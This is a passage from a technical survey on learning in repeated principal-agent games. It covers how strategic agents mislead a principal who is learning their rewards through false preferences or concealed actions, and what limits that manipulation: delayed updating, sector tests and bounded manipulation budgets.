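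2. His own regret is at most C√T, so no fixed action would have earned him much more than this total. For every action, u_a plus its average payment is therefore at most 1 plus a term of order (C + √K)/√T.
3. The average of these sums over all K actions is exactly 1. Since none of them is far above 1, none can be far below it either.

The principal needs on the order of (K³ + C²K²)/ε² rounds to learn the agent's rewards to within ε, up to a constant added to all of them. With five actions (K = 5), C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1.5 million rounds if the bound's constant factor is 1. She also pays the agent about 1 per round. If he knew his rewards and responded greedily, she would learn them to the same precision in 35 offers.

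With several agents, each agent's reward may depend on what the others do, so the principal learns one agent's rewards at a time. She signals to the other agents which actions to take and pays them 2 for complying. The agent she is studying gets a special signal. Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent has little regret for every signal considered separately, so what happened under other signals can't distort his response to this one. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in 1/ε and in M, the number of possible combinations of actions. M can be large, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. Some dependence on M is unavoidable, because the principal has to learn how each agent values every combination, and she learns only a little from each round.

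Once the principal has learned the game, she can calculate the best outcome that payments and signals can sustain, and pay the agents to play it. Zhang and colleagues prove that her average payoff then falls short of this optimum by at most order T^(−1/4), or T^(3/4) in total. Against some no-regret algorithms, even a principal who knew the game from the start could exceed the optimum by at most a vanishing amount. These guarantees do not cover the greedy learner in Liu and Ratliff's example, because his regret over the whole game can be linear.

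## A far-sighted agent who misleads the principal

A no-regret agent may be hard to predict, but he isn't trying to mislead the principal. An agent who knows his own rewards and expects to meet her again has a reason to mislead her, because she bases her later offers on what he does now. A principal who runs IPA, the binary search for each action's minimal incentive, assumes that every choice reflects the agent's true preferences.

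### Pretending to prefer another action

In the five-action example, an honest agent takes action 3 for a payment of 0.26. He gets 0.99 per round and the principal keeps 0.62. Suppose instead that he behaves from the first round as if action 4 were worth 1.54 to him, when it is really worth 0.61, and changes nothing else.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's true reward | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
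| Reward he pretends to have | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| Price the principal finds | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Principal's reward θ_a | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Her payoff after paying | −0.60 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.30 |

The principal can pay 0.81 for action 3 or pay nothing and get action 4, and both options leave her with 0.07. If the agent exaggerates very slightly less, she prefers action 3. He then gets about 0.73 + 0.81 = 1.54 per round. The extra 0.55 is his information rent, the payoff he gains because she does not know his preferences.

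The agent loses little by lying. With T = 10,000, he turns down about 33 of the 70 search offers and takes action 4 unpaid. This lowers his total payoff during the search by at most about 35, and afterwards he can gain up to 0.55 in every round.

Dogan and colleagues write the agent's problem as a search over pretended rewards, and Scheid and colleagues state the solution as a formula:

agent's payoff = max_a (θ_a + s_a) − min_a θ_a

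principal's payoff = min_a θ_a

The principal can always offer nothing and collect her own reward from whichever action the agent seems to favour. She won't pay for another action if that leaves her with less. The agent therefore pretends to favour the action that is worth least to her. For any other action a, he can then charge up to θ_a − min θ, which gives him s_a + θ_a − min θ. He can't get more than this, because she gets at least min θ by never paying. His payoff is largest for the action with the largest joint surplus, so he still steers her to action 3, and they share 1.61 whether or not he lies.

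The agent also gains from a smaller lie. If he admits that action 2 is his favourite but exaggerates how much he likes it, he can charge up to 0.64 for action 3 and get 1.37. In one of Dogan and colleagues' examples, the agent reports his favourite action's value as 7.8 instead of 6, which raises his payoff from 6.1 to 7.9, though by the formula he could have had 11.

The agent has to know the principal's rewards to get the maximum. If he demanded 0.85 for action 3, she would keep only 0.03 and would do better to offer nothing. He would then have to take action 4 for 0.61 to keep up the pretence, much less than he gets by being honest.

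The formula also assumes that she knows her own rewards. If she is still learning them, she can't easily tell two nearly equal options apart, and she will often choose action 4. He can prevent this by leaving her a small extra amount, g, on action 3. If she uses UCB, she then tries action 4 about 4 log T / g² times, by the estimate given earlier. Over 10,000 rounds he does best with g at about 0.18 and averages about 1.27. Over a million rounds he can reduce g to about 0.05 and average about 1.47.

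### Why his choices don't give him away

The principal cannot distinguish an agent who is lying from one who really values action 4 at 1.54, because both would make the same choices in response to the same offers. Dogan and colleagues conclude that she cannot prevent the lie.

The principal's regret guarantee still holds, but for the agent's pretended rewards instead of his real ones. This lowers the benchmark V from 0.62 to about 0.07. Against this benchmark, her regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Compared with what she would have kept from an honest agent, she loses about 0.55 per round, or 5,500 over 10,000 rounds.

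The lie is undetectable only if the agent sticks to one list of pretended rewards. Suppose he refused every offer during the search. IPA would set every price at about 1, and the principal would then pay 1 for action 3 and lose 0.12 per round, while the agent got 1.73. An honest agent would never refuse a payment for taking his favourite of the five actions, so Dogan and colleagues' linear program would find no list of rewards that fits these refusals. IPA includes no such check.

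Dogan and colleagues suggest that a principal with more information might do better, for instance if she knew the agent's reward values but not which action each belonged to. In the five-action example, the values range from 0.59 to 0.99, so an honest agent would never need more than 0.40 to take an action. A demand for 0.81 would reveal that the agent was lying. He could still swap the values and demand 0.40 for action 3, but he would get only 1.13.

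### Concealing what he can do

When actions are hidden, the agent can mislead the principal about which actions he has. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies this in a one-shot model that represents the end of a long learning process. The agent discloses a set of actions, the principal designs the best contract for that set without suspecting anything, and the agent then takes the action she expects. He must be able to produce the outcome probabilities of every action he discloses, since she could check them against the record.

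Suppose a success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent can succeed with any probability y at a cost of 0.4y. The joint surplus is largest, at 0.6, when the agent always succeeds.

| | Principal | Agent | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows all his actions | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| He conceals actions and she can verify costs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| He conceals actions and she can't verify costs | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

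If the principal can't verify costs, the agent discloses only two actions, doing nothing and succeeding with certainty at a claimed cost of 1. She has to pay 1 for a success, so he receives the whole surplus. The earlier formula gives the same answer, because the action worth least to her is doing nothing, which is worth zero.

If the principal can verify costs, the agent has to bear any cost he claims. But he can still hide his cheaper methods or waste effort. In the example, he raises his cost of guaranteed success from 0.40 to 0.56. He also discloses a range of lower success probabilities and sets their costs so that the principal would keep at most 0.22 from any of them. She then has no reason to offer less than the 0.78 needed for guaranteed success.

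Deng and Li prove that with verifiable costs the agent can always secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus. The example shows that he can't always get more. The principal has no such guarantee in general. But if she uses linear contracts, and the most productive action earns at most L times as much as the least productive one other than doing nothing, she keeps at least a fraction of order 1/log L. For L = 100, their bound guarantees her about 4% of the surplus, and in their worst example she keeps 18%.

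Concealment never helps the principal in this setting, but it can increase the total payoff. A fully informed principal sometimes settles for a less productive action to save on payments, and an agent who conceals that action may lead her to pay for a better one.

These results depend on the principal taking what she observes at face value. Most of the learning algorithms for hidden actions described earlier have the same weakness, because they assume the agent responds to each contract without considering later ones.

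### Delaying the use of what she learns

The principal can make lying less attractive by waiting before she acts on what she learns. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses this idea against an agent who discounts the future. He values a payoff of 1 received ℓ rounds from now at γ^ℓ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. He knows everything about the game, including her algorithm, while she knows neither side's rewards nor γ.

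If his behaviour today can't affect her offers for the next ℓ rounds, the most he can gain by misleading her today is

2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

where all payoffs lie between −B and B. He can change his payoff in a later round by at most 2B, and the formula limits the discounted sum of these changes. The table gives the delay needed when B is 1.

| Discount factor γ | Present value of 1 received in 100 rounds | Limit on his gain with no delay | Delay that reduces the limit to 0.01 |
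|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 20 | 73 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 200 | 986 rounds |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 2,000 | 12,200 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | none | no delay is enough |

The five-action example shows why discounting is essential. When the principal first offers 0.5 for action 3, the lying agent takes action 4 and gets 0.61 instead of 1.23, so he gives up 0.62. Suppose this one refusal raised his payoff by 0.55 in every later round. With γ = 0.9 and no delay, that future gain is worth 4.95 to him now, so he refuses. If the principal waits 20 rounds before using his answer, the gain is worth only 0.60, and he accepts. An agent who doesn't discount would refuse in both cases, because over 10,000 rounds he would gain about 5,500 with no delay and about 5,490 with the 20-round delay.

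To learn a price more precisely, the principal has to wait longer after each offer. When an offer is only slightly better for the agent than his favourite action, he loses almost nothing by refusing it, so even a small future gain makes a lie worthwhile. To make him honest to within 1/10,000 when γ is 0.9, she has to wait 116 rounds after each offer, so a 14-offer search for one price would take about 1,600 rounds.

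During a delay, the principal can repeat her current offer or ignore the agent's choices. Wu and colleagues set the delay at about (log T)² rounds, which is long enough for any γ below 1 once T is large enough, but T may have to be very large. In a game of a million rounds, their schedule gives a delay of 81 rounds. With γ = 0.9, this limits the gain from a lie to 0.004, but with γ = 0.99 the limit is 89, which is too high to offer real protection.

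### Sector tests

Once the agent is nearly myopic, the principal can learn his preferences from his choices. In Wu and colleagues' model, the agent's type is drawn at random each round from a finite set. The principal posts a menu of lotteries over her own possible actions, which may be contracts. The agent picks a lottery by reporting a type, truthfully or not, and then takes a hidden action.

The agent's choice from the menu doesn't change if all his rewards double or rise by the same amount. So if the principal has three possible actions, a single angle on a circle describes each type's preferences. A lottery that slightly favours some of her actions over others also has an angle, and the agent picks the lottery whose angle is closest to his own.

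The principal uses a sector test to find out whether any type's angle lies in a given part of the circle. She offers three lotteries, one aimed at the middle of the sector and one on either side. If any agent picks the middle one, the sector contains a type. She keeps offering this menu long enough for every type to turn up, then halves the sectors that remain. Here are four of the tests for two types, at 40° and 100°.

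| Sector | Angles on the menu | The 40° type picks | The 100° type picks | Does she keep the sector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | −45°, 45°, 135° | 45° | 135° | yes |
| 90° to 180° | 45°, 135°, 225° | 45° | 135° | yes |
| 0° to 45° | −22.5°, 22.5°, 67.5° | 22.5° | 67.5° | yes |
| 45° to 90° | 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° | 22.5° | 112.5° | no |

With more than three actions, each type has several angles. The principal finds them one at a time and has to work out which belong to the same type. She does this by adding lotteries to the menu for the types she has already located, so that their choices do not interfere with the next test.

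The number of rounds used for tests grows only as a power of log T. In the remaining rounds, the principal runs a version of UCB over menus in which every type of agent strictly prefers the lottery meant for him. The margin of that preference is large enough to offset both her remaining errors and the agent's small remaining incentive to lie.

Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T·(log T)³. The benchmark is the most the principal could earn per round from a myopic agent if she knew both sides' rewards and how often each type occurs. They chose this benchmark because they consider the best result against a strategic agent too hard to calculate in most cases. Unlike the guarantee for IPA, this bound depends on the agent's real preferences, so a discounting agent can't reduce the benchmark by lying.

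The guarantee is useful only in a very long game. Of a million rounds, about 531,000 go to sector tests. After that, the principal updates her menu once every 82 rounds, so she learns about her own rewards from only about 5,700 rounds. Even with its constant set to 1, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds, and the real constant may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The method also requires a finite list of contracts and types with distinct preferences, so the √T rate doesn't contradict the slower rates for unrestricted contracts.

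### A limited budget for manipulation

If the agent does not discount the future, the principal needs something else to limit the agent's lies. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) assumes that the agent can spend only a limited amount on lying.

In their game, the principal contributes u and the agent contributes v towards a target ζ (zeta) that only he knows. Both want the total to match the target, and each prefers the other to do more of the work:

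principal's cost = (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

agent's cost = (ζ − u − v)² + v²

She commits to a rule for how her contribution will respond to his, instead of paying him. If she knew ζ, the rule would lead him to contribute exactly what she wanted. Since she doesn't, she estimates it from noisy observations of his past contributions. If β is 1.5 and the target is 1, she wants him to contribute 0.31 while she contributes 0.23. He would like her to believe that the target is 3, because she would then contribute the whole 1 herself.

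To raise her estimate, he contributes more than is best for him in the current round. The manipulation budget C limits how much these deviations can cost him over the game, on average. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret is of order

max(log T, min(C, T))

With constants set to 1 and a million rounds, regret is about 14 if the agent never manipulates and about 1,000 if C is 1,000. If C grows in proportion to T, regret is linear in T.

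The proof that the principal can't do better relies on imitation. Suppose the agent's target is 1, but he adds 0.046 to his contribution in every round. The principal then sees exactly what she would see from an honest agent whose target is 1.1. A learning rule that correctly identifies the honest agent's target will therefore be wrong by 0.1 about the imitator's. With β = 1.5, the agent loses about 0.003 per round by imitating and gains about 0.03, so he has good reason to do it.

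Over 10,000 rounds, this imitation uses about 31 units of his budget, and her squared errors add up to 100. With half the budget, he could cause half as much squared error. Her regret is within constant factors of her total squared error plus his total squared manipulation, so it must grow at least in proportion to C until it reaches order T.

The log T term comes from noise. After t observations, her squared error is still about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T. This is much lower than the √T of a bandit problem because she learns something about the target every round and small errors cause her very little loss.

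A simple rule achieves the best rate. In each round, the principal subtracts the known effect of her own estimate from the agent's observed contribution, averages the results and rescales the average to estimate the target. She doesn't need to know C, but she can't control it, just as she can't make an agent discount the future.

### When manipulation helps the principal

Güçlü and colleagues also give an example in which the agent's manipulation reduces the principal's regret. The principal uses only the latest observation and forgets to rescale it, so with β = 1.5 and no manipulation, her estimate averages 0.46 when the target is 1. The agent wants her to believe the target is 3, so he pushes her estimate upwards. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, he raises it to 0.48, which is closer to the truth.

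Manipulation with this budget reduces the principal's loss only slightly, from about 0.1461 per round to 0.1457, which is close to the lowest loss that any budget produces. At a budget of 0.01 per round, her loss rises to 0.1546, because the agent's manipulation directly harms her more than the better estimate helps her. She would do far better to correct her rule, since the averaging rule brings her loss per round down to zero over time against an honest agent. With β = 2, even the smallest amount of manipulation makes her worse off.
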